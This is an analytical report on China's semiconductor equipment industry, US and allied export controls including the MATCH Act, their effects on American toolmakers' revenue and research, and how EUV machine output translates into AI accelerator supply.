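In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not produce immersion scanners at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as embarrassing for that forecast. Five machines in trials are not enough to refute it, but 20 machines running well in production by the end of 2027 would make the mid-2030s look much too late.

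### EUV is still at the prototype stage

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype that could generate EUV light but hadn't made any chips. In the summer of 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that it still had not exposed a wafer. The Chinese government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

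Chinese researchers are working on more than one EUV light source. One group fires a laser at tin, as ASML does, and converts 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. A commercial machine would need roughly 5.5 percent. Another group uses an electric discharge and has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. All else being equal, each exposure would take about six times as long with a sixth of the power.

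*Innovation under Pressure* explains that engineers developing EUV scanners can apply much of what they know from DUV scanners about moving the wafer, controlling vibration and calibrating the machine. They can't reuse the lenses, and contamination from tin in the light source can quickly spoil the mirrors that replace them. Fabs would also need nearly flawless masks, and no Chinese company is known to have a proven tool for writing the most advanced ones.

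In the article's best case, which it calls speculative, Huawei and its partners make small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027. The 2030 estimate seems more credible. ASML took about six years to get from its first production-ready machines to chips in commercial products, and the Chinese project doesn't yet have a production-ready machine. The experience of former ASML engineers could shorten the work, but a fab would still have to find and fix faults that appear only in regular production.

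### YMTC and the causes of China's progress

YMTC, China's leading NAND maker, began trying to remove American companies from its supply chain in 2019. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, according to Nikkei Asia reporting cited by CSIS, and YMTC formed several large partnerships with Chinese equipment makers. No significant American export controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it acted partly because it feared being treated like the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which the United States had cut off from American chips in April 2018.

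In 2022 the United States cut YMTC off from American tools and servicing. Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that by November 2026 the company was aiming for 70 percent Chinese equipment and still needed foreign tools for its advanced NAND. This casts doubt on the claim in *Innovation under Pressure* that YMTC already has an advanced production line with only Chinese tools. Still, Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has passed 50 percent Chinese equipment, a large change for a company that had relied heavily on foreign suppliers.

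State money has helped Chinese toolmakers throughout. The national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, bought a stake in AMEC in 2015, and NAURA received $1.3 billion in government support in 2021. The fund's third phase has about $47 billion for the whole chip industry, though officials have been slow to spend it after earlier corruption scandals. Money can pay for research and for years of losses, but it doesn't guarantee a good tool. SMEE had government backing and was still about three years late with its first 28-nanometre scanner. In March 2026 a group of industry leaders, including the heads of YMTC and NAURA, called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

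The large home market gives Chinese equipment makers experience in working fabs, which subsidies can't buy directly. YMTC and CXMT are both expanding, so Chinese suppliers have new production lines to compete for. NAURA has about 3,000 etching chambers in use, and AMEC had more than 5,000 by the end of 2024. The worldwide shortage of tools has also reportedly led more Chinese chipmakers to try local ones.

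American and other foreign equipment makers also trained Chinese customers, helped them plan fabs and sometimes did research for them on advanced processes. Until October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell components and expert advice to Chinese equipment makers. CSIS adds that some of China's know-how came from industrial espionage, including state-backed hacking.

The effect of export controls is harder to isolate. Research spending at eight large Chinese equipment makers was growing very fast before the broad American controls of October 2022 and grew somewhat more slowly afterwards, so the controls can't have started the expansion. But the Chinese share of the world market for polishing tools jumped from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, and Piotech made most of its gains at about the same time. The controls probably made fabs more willing to try Chinese tools,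 as both *Innovation under Pressure* and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argue, while making it harder for the toolmakers to get foreign parts and advice.

How hard a machine is to build predicts China's progress better than any of these causes. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China still came to dominate that business. In lithography, Chinese firms have had government money, a huge home market and, since 2019, no access to new EUV machines, yet they have only 0.2 percent of world sales.

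## Do export controls weaken the American industry?

American equipment makers argue that limits on sales to China reduce their revenue and therefore their research. Supporters of the limits reply that every tool sold to a Chinese fab helps China make chips that the United States doesn't want it to have. The strength of both arguments depends on which sales the rules block.

### What the controls cover

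For decades the United States let China buy older chipmaking tools while keeping the newest for its allies. A 2002 government review stated this policy explicitly, according to CSIS. As the leading edge advanced, China could buy more advanced tools after a delay of several years. The Biden administration said it intended to end this sliding scale.

The present controls date from 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, cancelled ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to SMIC. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, a list of organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. The listing covered only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Most tools work at several nodes, so few fit that description. The department also kept granting licences for sales to SMIC, according to the bipartisan House Select Committee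 on the Chinese Communist Party.

In October 2022 the United States added much broader rules, some of which applied to all of China. Japan and the Netherlands then tightened their own controls, though not as much.

| Kind of control | What it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sales to a named company | A newer company that isn't on the list can buy instead |
| End-use rule | Sales for a purpose, such as making advanced chips | Suppliers can't easily check how a fab uses a tool |
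| Countrywide rule | Sales of one type of tool to anyone in China | Slightly less capable tools remain on sale |
| US persons rule | Work by Americans for certain Chinese fabs | Chinese customers ask suppliers to keep Americans off the job |
| Foreign Direct Product Rule | Foreign-made tools that depend on American technology | Allied governments object |

The Select Committee argues that the United States could apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to any foreign chipmaking tool. Even if Tokyo Electron built an etching tool in Japan without American parts, the tool would still contain chips that control it, and the foundry that made those chips would probably have used American equipment. The United States hasn't applied the rule that broadly. ASML, for example, can still sell its older immersion DUV scanners to most Chinese companies, because only certain named firms are barred from buying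 them.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to close such gaps. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the April version would have banned sales of DUV scanners to all of China and named five Chinese companies for tighter restrictions: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC.

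The Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), set out a timetable:

1. Within 60 days of the law taking effect, the Commerce and State departments list the tools and Chinese facilities it covers.
2. Meanwhile, they try to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls on both sales and servicing.
3. Within 150 days, Commerce applies countrywide controls to American-made tools, and the two departments tell Congress whether each ally has matched them.
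4. If an ally hasn't, and diplomacy has failed, Commerce extends American controls to tools from that country.

The departments could extend the deadline for an ally once, by up to 90 days. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the 150 days would end in late May 2027 and the extension in late August. Chinese fabs could stockpile tools during those months, so the bill requires officials who want an extension to report what they have done to prevent this. The bill also covers foreign tools with any amount of American content. The countrywide controls exempt existing fabs in China owned by non-Chinese companies.

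Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Match Act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). ANP's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reports that in November the Dutch parliament asked Congress not to pass the bill in its current form. The main objection is over who decides on export restrictions. The Dutch cabinet says the Netherlands should determine what Dutch companies export, and the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on restrictions together. China has objected too, calling the planned measures a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

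The Dutch also have money at stake. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A senator warned that the U.S. bill was too broad and might be postponed until 2027, according to the same article.

On the day that article appeared, 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the act, said this version was softer than the original (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The April deadlines may have changed in the softer version.

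The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was likely to pass the bill within days, along with two measures on AI chips, though the House had not yet voted. Support had grown after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the smuggling of its chips to China.

### The industry's argument

The case against the controls combines several claims:

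- China accounts for a large share of equipment sales.
- Other buyers don't replace the sales that controls stop.
- Revenue pays for research, so research falls when sales do.
- With less research, American firms lose their technological lead.
- Chinese fabs turn to Chinese, Japanese and European suppliers, which grow stronger as a result.

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich make most of this case in a CSIS report, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. They emphasize "design-out", in which Chinese fabs redesign their production lines to avoid American tools. They think broad American controls have greatly sped this up, because Chinese customers no longer trust American suppliers to deliver. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, an American maker of inspection tools, paid for the report. Both companies would gain from looser rules, so the evidence for each step deserves a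 close look.

Simple arithmetic shows how the claims about sales and research fit together. Let *s* be China's share of a firm's revenue, *b* the share of its Chinese sales that controls block, and *f* the fraction of blocked sales that other buyers replace. Let *e* measure how closely research follows revenue, so that *e* is 1 if a 10 percent fall in revenue leads to a 10 percent cut in research. The share of research lost is

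$$L = s \times b \times (1 - f) \times e$$

If *f* is close to 1 or *e* is close to 0, the loss is small however much the firm sells to China.

### China's share of sales

Equipment sales to China grew while the export controls became much stricter. China's chipmakers spent $38 billion with ASML, Applied, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to data that the companies gave the House Select Committee on the CCP. These sales made up 39 percent of the five companies' revenue in 2024. Company accounts collected by CSIS show that the three American firms' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figure was an estimate.

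Stockpiling probably explains a good deal of the recent growth. American officials had said since 2022 that they would update the controls every year, which gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy before the next update. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less, because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had. A month later, a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. Many of the tools had probably not yet been installed.

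The 39 percent is therefore a poor baseline for estimating the cost of export controls. If a fab buys a tool in 2024 that it would otherwise have bought in 2026, the supplier's 2026 sales will be lower even if no new rule takes effect.

China's share has since fallen. In their 2025 fiscal years, Applied, Lam and KLA got nearly $19 billion in revenue from China, about 32 percent of their combined total of roughly $59 billion. Japan's front-end toolmakers, presumably including Tokyo Electron, also sold less there in the year to March 2026. According to SEMI, China's share of global equipment purchases fell from about 42 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2025.

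China's purchases from foreign suppliers probably fell in 2025, since its total purchases hardly changed and its own toolmakers gained ground. Applied says the controls contributed to this. China's falling share of the five companies' sales isn't enough to show a decline, because the share can also fall when sales elsewhere grow. The companies had about $59 billion in sales outside China in 2024. If that rose to $80 billion while Chinese sales stayed at $38 billion, China's share would drop from 39 to 32 percent.

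### Whether other buyers replace lost sales

Gregory Allen argues in the CSIS study of toolmakers' sales and exports, which the RAND Corporation funded, that controls moved demand more than they destroyed it. He reasons that demand for tools comes from demand for chips, so if China can't buy the tools to make advanced chips, fabs in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy them and make the chips instead. China, meanwhile, buys more tools for older nodes. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company models world demand for wafers and that it doesn't matter which country makes them.

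The argument that toolmakers can recover lost Chinese sales elsewhere works well for ASML, because a Chinese fab that can't buy its advanced scanners can't buy equivalent ones from another supplier. It is less convincing for Lam. If a Chinese foundry barred from buying Lam's etching tools cancels its new fab and the chip orders go to Taiwan, Lam can sell similar tools there. But if the foundry equips the fab with tools from Tokyo Electron or AMEC, China still makes the chips, Taiwanese foundries don't need extra tools, and Lam loses the sale permanently.

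IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at risk from the original bill at up to $9 billion. The research firm Morningstar put them at 5 billion to 7 billion euros, according to ABC News, or 15 to 21 percent of ASML's 2025 sales. Morningstar also thought that ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers.

The House Select Committee on the CCP says some toolmakers have acknowledged that they don't need China for long-term growth. This is fairly strong evidence, because companies that want looser controls have no obvious reason to say so. But these may not include all three American firms, and a company can keep growing while earning less than it would have without the controls.

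The AI boom makes it easier, for now, to replace lost Chinese sales. The three American firms' combined revenue in their latest quarter was about $7.4 billion higher than a year earlier, whereas their Chinese sales in fiscal 2025 averaged less than $5 billion a quarter. Some of the growth may have come from China, but probably not most of it. When a shortage of components limits output, a tool that doesn't go to China can go to another customer on the waiting list, unless customers elsewhere lack clean rooms to put it in. In a downturn there may be no waiting list, and the firms would be much less likely to replace a blocked sale.

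Service income is harder to replace than tool sales. The April version of the MATCH Act would have banned servicing at the Chinese facilities it covered. Under that ban, Lam could send its engineers to another country and sell new tools in Taiwan, but it would still lose the maintenance contracts on machines already in Wuhan. Estimates of the cost that count only new tools therefore leave out the steadiest part of a toolmaker's income.

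### What the ITIF model assumes

The best-known estimate of lost research comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants to keep controls to a minimum. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* models what would happen if American chip companies lost some or all of their sales to China, starting from 2024. It covers companies that sell chips such as processors and memory, not equipment makers.

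| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Revenue lost in the first year | Research lost | Industry jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $76.7bn | About $14bn | Over 80,000 |
| 50% | $38.4bn | About $7bn | Over 40,000 |
| 25% | $19.2bn | About $3bn | About 20,000 |
| 10% (limited to listed companies) | $7.7bn | About $1bn | Over 8,000 |

American firms had $318 billion of revenue in 2024, about $77 billion of it from China. To estimate lost research spending, ITIF multiplies the lost revenue by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue that the industry spent on research that year. It also assumes that employment falls with revenue and that each lost job eliminates another 5.7 jobs elsewhere in the economy. A full cutoff would therefore eliminate almost 500,000 jobs elsewhere. After five years, American firms' share of the world chip market would be 38 percent instead of 48, and Chinese firms' share would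 be 7.5 percent instead of 6.3.

In the formula above, *s* is 24 percent and ITIF sets *b*, *e* and 1 − *f* to 1 in the full cutoff, so research falls by 24 percent. The model assumes that no lost sales are replaced and that companies cut research in proportion to the loss, and it doesn't test either assumption. The other scenarios are the same result multiplied by a half, a quarter and a tenth.

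ITIF also assumes that the United States doesn't use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so foreign rivals are free to take every lost sale. In the full cutoff, South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion, European firms $15.3 billion and Chinese firms only $9.1 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of the lost revenue goes to companies outside China. Controls that also applied to those companies would have quite different effects.

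The five-year results start from an oddly low American share of the Chinese market. In the scenario where American firms lose half their sales, they have about 16 percent of that market, which implies about 31 percent with no controls. Their actual share in 2024 was 51 percent. The model therefore seems to be based on the assumption that they would lose much of their share with or without controls.

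A sudden, complete loss of the Chinese market would still hurt American chip companies badly. But ITIF describes this scenario as hypothetical, and actual controls have been much narrower.

### Whether research falls with revenue

ITIF calls its assumption about research spending conservative, arguing that companies usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. But Lam raised its research spending in the last downturn, and raised it by about another 10 percent in the year to June 2025. Over the two years, its research spending grew by more than a fifth while its revenue grew by about 6 percent.

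Lam's research spending therefore didn't fall when China became less important to the American firms as a group. This is limited evidence that the controls do no harm, because the first year was a cyclical downturn and Lam expected its customers to come back. A company might cut research if it thought a large market had closed permanently. Rising demand for AI chips also gave Lam a reason to spend more, and without the controls it might have raised spending even faster.

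KLA could lose all its sales in China without cutting research. Those sales were about $4 billion in fiscal 2025. At KLA's fiscal 2026 gross margin of 61 percent, they would contribute about $2.5 billion towards research, overheads and profit. KLA returned more than that to shareholders in fiscal 2026, so it could have covered the loss by paying them less, though they might have objected.

A company that can afford to develop a new tool may still decide not to if export controls shrink its market. Suppose a tool costs $600 million to develop, and KLA expects to make $2 million on each one before counting that cost. If it can sell 400 worldwide, it earns $800 million and recovers its investment. If 130 of those sales would have been to China and export controls block them, the other 270 bring in $540 million. KLA would lose $60 million on the project, so it would have good reason to cancel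 it.

This effect should be smallest for the most advanced tools, because Chinese fabs already can't buy many of them and sensible toolmakers don't plan on those sales. It should be larger for tools that serve older nodes, where China buys heavily. These categories overlap, though, because many tools work across several nodes, and an improvement made for one node may help another.

If the three American firms spend about 12 percent of revenue on research, that comes to about $7 billion a year. China accounts for 32 percent of their revenue, so if they lost all Chinese sales, replaced none of them, and cut research in proportion, research spending would fall by about $2.3 billion a year. If controls blocked half of Chinese sales and other buyers replaced half of those, revenue would fall by 8 percent and research spending by less than $600 million a year. The second case seems closer to what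 tighter controls would do in the present boom, but the replacement rate is a guess and could be much lower in a slump.

The effect of a given cut in research on the firms' technological lead is even harder to estimate. The three firms' combined market share held steady in 2025, so there is no sign of decline yet. But market share changes slowly, and research that a firm drops in 2026 might not affect its share until chipmakers choose tools for a node several years later.

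### Who gains when American firms can't sell

The claim about foreign rivals has good support, some of it from people who want tighter controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that as the United States restricted its own toolmakers, non-American toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from Chinese companies on American restriction lists, though partial figures for early 2025 showed a slight fall in that revenue. The committee concluded that American controls had put American firms at a disadvantage.

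Reinsch and colleagues also agree with Allen on this point. They recommend fewer unilateral controls and new incentives for allies to join in. Allen argues in a CSIS study that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. That leaves a choice between loosening American rules and extending them to Japan and the Netherlands. The MATCH Act takes the second approach, and one of its stated aims is to end the uneven playing field for American producers, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

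The evidence that controls strengthen Chinese toolmakers is more mixed. According to the Select Committee, their share of the Chinese market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, as controls were tightening. But China's drive to replace foreign tools began well before the controls, and the controls also deny Chinese toolmakers parts and advice.

Allen distinguishes between China's desire to replace foreign tools and its ability to do so. The American action against ZTE in 2018 clearly increased the desire, and later controls probably added to it. But by 2022, the Chinese government and many chipmakers may already have wanted domestic tools about as much as they could. The Select Committee similarly suggests that Chinese toolmakers may not be able to make good use of much more money. If so, further controls would add little to China's existing effort.

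The argument is weaker for individual fabs, which have little reason to risk a production line on a Chinese tool while they can buy a proven one from Lam. If Lam can't sell, a Chinese supplier may get the order and gain experience from it. For tools such as etchers, where Chinese products are already close to good enough, these orders probably matter more than government enthusiasm.

Allen argues that selling China more chipmaking equipment wouldn't persuade it to stop developing its own. In Allen's thought experiment, the United States offers to sell China nuclear submarines, and the Chinese navy buys them, copies them and keeps building its own. The analogy supports the narrow point that a government set on independence won't give up that goal just because imports are available. It is little help in estimating how fast Chinese toolmakers would progress, because chip fabs, unlike navies,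 choose suppliers partly on cost and yield.

### What continued sales build

The opposing argument is that American and allied toolmakers are equipping the companies that the controls target. Five Chinese chip companies on American restriction lists were among the top customers of each of the five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Four of the toolmakers earned 45 percent of their Chinese revenue over those years from companies that are now on such lists.

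The United States restricted some of these companies only after the sales. The committee didn't look for illegal sales and doesn't accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. It suggests that in 2023 and 2024 Lam may have shifted some sales from restricted companies to newer ones that replaced them. The United States later restricted those newer companies too. Such a shift would be legal, but it would show how easily a list of restricted companies becomes outdated.

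The committee also reports that state-owned companies provided 69 percent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. This is weaker evidence of a security risk, because a state-owned fab may make only chips for cars, and a private company such as Huawei can matter more to China's advanced chip effort than most state-owned ones.

Scanners provide the clearest evidence. ASML sold more than half of its immersion DUV systems to China in 2024. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with ASML scanners, and no Chinese company could have supplied machines that good. Without them, SMIC's advanced production would be much smaller or might not exist. A countrywide ban that covers only newer immersion scanners has limited value, because buyers in China don't need the best model and most of them can still buy older ones.

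Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that supporters of the MATCH Act also worry that the five companies named in the bill could buy tools for older fabs and later move them to advanced ones. Many deposition and etching tools could be moved this way. This is a reason for caution, but nobody has published figures on how often it happens.

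The argument holds only if stopping a sale also leaves China with less capacity than it would otherwise have. There is some evidence that this has happened. Allen finds that earlier controls reversed progress in NAND manufacturing and smartphone chip design, though nobody can yet say for how long. YMTC later moved to more than 50 percent Chinese equipment in its newest fab, which suggests that such setbacks can be temporary.

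When Lam sells an etching tool to a Chinese fab, the fab can make more chips, but the Chinese toolmaker AMEC may lose an order and the experience that comes with it. CSIS says stockpiling of foreign tools may have temporarily slowed the growth of Chinese toolmakers. Continued sales can therefore raise China's chip output now while delaying its independence in tools. Which effect matters more depends partly on how far ahead a government is planning. A government that expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive would care most about chip output now, while one planning for 2040 might care more about who makes the tools.

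Stockpiling has also weakened the controls. Each announcement that more rules were coming gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy, so the threat of controls increased the capacity that the controls were supposed to limit. Banning new sales doesn't affect the machines these fabs already own. A ban on parts and servicing would affect them gradually as they wore out, but the fabs have stockpiled spare parts too.

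The costs and benefits of controls vary with the type of tool. China has no good substitute for advanced scanners, and ASML can probably sell most of the machines elsewhere, so controls on them limit China a lot and cost ASML relatively little. Controls on common etching and deposition tools limit China less and cost the seller more, because Chinese and Japanese suppliers can take many of the lost orders. KLA's inspection tools are probably closer to scanners, because KLA has no credible rival of similar size.

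American companies lead in etching and deposition but don't make advanced scanners. The American controls that hurt American firms most are therefore often the least effective, and the most effective ones need Dutch cooperation. If Japan and the Netherlands matched American rules, Lam would no longer lose Chinese orders to Tokyo Electron, but it could still lose them to AMEC and NAURA.

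## How equipment becomes AI compute

Record equipment sales add to AI compute only if the tools reach a fab, the fab produces working chips, and a data centre has room and power for the finished accelerators. These steps take time, and a shortage at one can waste gains at the others. SEMI (2026) reported record billings for the third quarter of 2026, but hardly any of the tools behind them can have helped make a chip that was in use by the end of that quarter.

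### The delays along the way

ASML publishes more about its output than most equipment makers do. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard type, in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had concluded that this wouldn't be enough. In an interview about the company's results (*ASML Holding NV*, 2026), he said customers were ordering machines for 2028 and asking about 2029 and 2030.

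A chipmaker that orders an EUV machine now may therefore wait until 2028. Many other tools arrive sooner. Applied's unfilled system orders came to about four months of sales at the end of fiscal 2025, though the wait has probably grown since.

ASML's revenue growth is a poor guide to how many more tools it is shipping. The company expects sales to grow 36 percent in 2026, yet it will ship about as many immersion DUV scanners as in 2025. Some of the growth comes from upgrades to machines that customers already own. ASML has also negotiated new prices with its main customers, which should start to raise its margins in 2027. Higher prices raise ASML's profits but don't give chipmakers more capacity unless ASML spends the money on expansion.

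ASML doesn't need new clean rooms for the planned increases, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the July investor call. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is shortening its tests, converting research space to production and working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks. Removing the suppliers' bottlenecks is probably harder than making the changes at ASML, since suppliers make most of each machine.

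After delivery, the fab has to install the tool and get it working with the rest of the fab. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by October 2026 and was installing tools for production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's investor call. On the same call, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which it expects to start production in the first half of 2028.

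Upgrades are much quicker because the machine is already in place. ASML's third-quarter service and upgrade sales were €400 million above its forecast, mainly because chipmakers bought more upgrades. But the rest of the factory still has to keep pace with the faster scanner (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its *Methodology* that a finished logic wafer then takes about 10 weeks to become a shipped accelerator. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. In another analysis, Epoch AI assumes 16 weeks. Both figures are much shorter than the time it takes to build a fab.

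The wait for a data centre is the hardest to predict. People in the industry measure data centres by how many gigawatts of electrical power they can draw. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in the podcast interview *Dylan Patel* (2026) that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. Big technology companies spent some of their money that year on construction for 2027 and deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. Patel also described delays at several cloud companies' sites.

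| Step | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order to delivered tool | About four months to more than a year | Applied's backlog in 2025, ASML's orders for 2028 |
| Announcement of a fab to first production | About 15 to 20 months | TSMC's extra fab in Tainan |
| Tool installation to first production | Up to about a year | TSMC's second fab in Arizona |
| Finished logic wafer to shipped accelerator | 8 to 14 weeks | Epoch AI |
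| Start of packaging to shipped accelerator | 6 to 10 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Shipped accelerator to running compute | Short if a site has power, possibly years if not | Data centre and grid delays |

Some of these delays overlap, because chipmakers order tools while still constructing the building. Even so, an EUV machine ordered in December 2026 and delivered in early 2028 would probably not add to the supply of working AI compute until late 2028 or 2029.

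### How many accelerators one EUV machine can support

An estimate for a single machine helps show whether EUV output limits AI processors. If the machine exposes *E* wafers an hour for *H* hours a year, each wafer needs *L* EUV layers and yields *G* good dies, and each accelerator uses *D* processor dies, then the number of accelerators per year is

$$A = \frac{E \times H}{L} \times \frac{G}{D}$$

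Nvidia's Rubin accelerator is a good example because it moves the company's AI processors to 3 nanometres. ASML rates its current EUV machine at 230 wafers an hour. At that rate, a machine running 80 percent of the time makes about 1.6 million exposures a year. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* gives about 19 EUV layers for the cheaper version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process and about 25 for the original. At 20 layers, one machine can support about 81,000 wafers a year.

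Each Rubin accelerator joins two large processor dies. About 60 dies of roughly 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50 and 85 percent. A yield of 70 percent gives 42 good dies, or 21 accelerators, per wafer. At that yield, one EUV machine could support about 1.7 million accelerators a year.

The exposure rate is the least certain number. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, tried to infer the real rate from an SK Hynix order for about 40 EUV machines. Chen assumes half of them will support an extra 100,000 DRAM wafers a month with five EUV layers each. That gives four machines per layer, so each has to process 25,000 wafers a month, or only about 43 an hour at 80 percent uptime. Chen suggests the rate may be this low because the wafers need long exposures or the machines stop often for cleaning.

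The inference is shaky because SK Hynix could have ordered some of the machines for later expansion, especially since delivery slots are so scarce. But another estimate is also well below the official rate. According to Kandek (2026), a blog post reporting Patel's figures, one gigawatt of Rubin-class accelerators needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM. Together, these wafers require about 2 million EUV exposures and 3.5 machines. That implies about 80 wafers an hour at 80 percent uptime, which the table uses as its low case.

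| Yield | Accelerators per machine per year, at 80 wafers an hour | At 230 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420,000 | 1.2 million |
| 70% | 590,000 | 1.7 million |
| 85% | 710,000 | 2.1 million |

Even the low case suggests that EUV did not limit the supply of AI processors in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 400,000 wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres that year. Many of those wafers needed fewer than 20 EUV layers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, use a process with about 10 to 14, according to Live in the Future's *Supply Chain*. Even if every wafer had needed 20, the work would have kept only about 14 machines busy at 80 wafers an hour, or five at the official rate. Chipmakers had about 300 EUV machines in use in early 2026.

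The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC may get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV machines in 2027, but wants about 45 (LaPedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). By the same arithmetic, at 80 wafers an hour, the missing seven could have supported about 196,000 3-nanometre wafers a year, nearly half of what the four AI chip designers used in 2025. TSMC could make up for some of the shortfall by giving AI customers more of its existing capacity.

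### What phones and memory take

AI designers can get more processors without new tools by taking wafers from other customers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined, according to Epoch AI. The designers can afford to outbid phone makers because logic wafers made up only about $7 billion of their $52 billion component bill that year. Paying 50 percent more for wafers would have raised that bill by about 7 percent. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that across AI's supply chain, a more expensive input barely changes the cost of the final product when it is a small part of that cost.

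AI chip designers could still take a useful amount of capacity from phones, but after that they would need new fabs. Smartphones brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68 percent (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Nodes of 5 nanometres and below provided 69 percent of wafer revenue. If every phone chip came from those nodes, phones would account for about 30 percent of the revenue from them.

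Memory makers need fewer EUV layers per wafer than logic chipmakers but process far more wafers. SK Hynix used four EUV layers in one generation of DRAM and planned at least five in the next. By Kandek's wafer counts, the DRAM for a gigawatt of Rubin needs roughly 680,000 to 850,000 EUV exposures, while the logic chips need about 1.2 million. Memory therefore accounts for about 40 percent of those exposures, so an estimate that covered only processors would greatly understate the EUV capacity needed.

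Kandek's figures may overstate the EUV work per gigawatt. At 21 accelerators per wafer, 55,000 wafers would make nearly 1.2 million accelerators, and a gigawatt divided among them is less than 900 watts each. Nvidia's Blackwell processors draw 1,000 watts or more, not counting cooling and networking. The wafer count may include central processors and networking chips, or assume lower yields.

Memory makers are also taking many of the new machines. Memory accounted for 51 percent of ASML's shipments in the first quarter of 2026, according to *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026). DUV still prints most of the core layers in memory chips, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*. Many of the shipments for memory were therefore probably DUV scanners.

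### The memory shortage

The main bottleneck for AI accelerators shifted from packaging to memory. The four big designers used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

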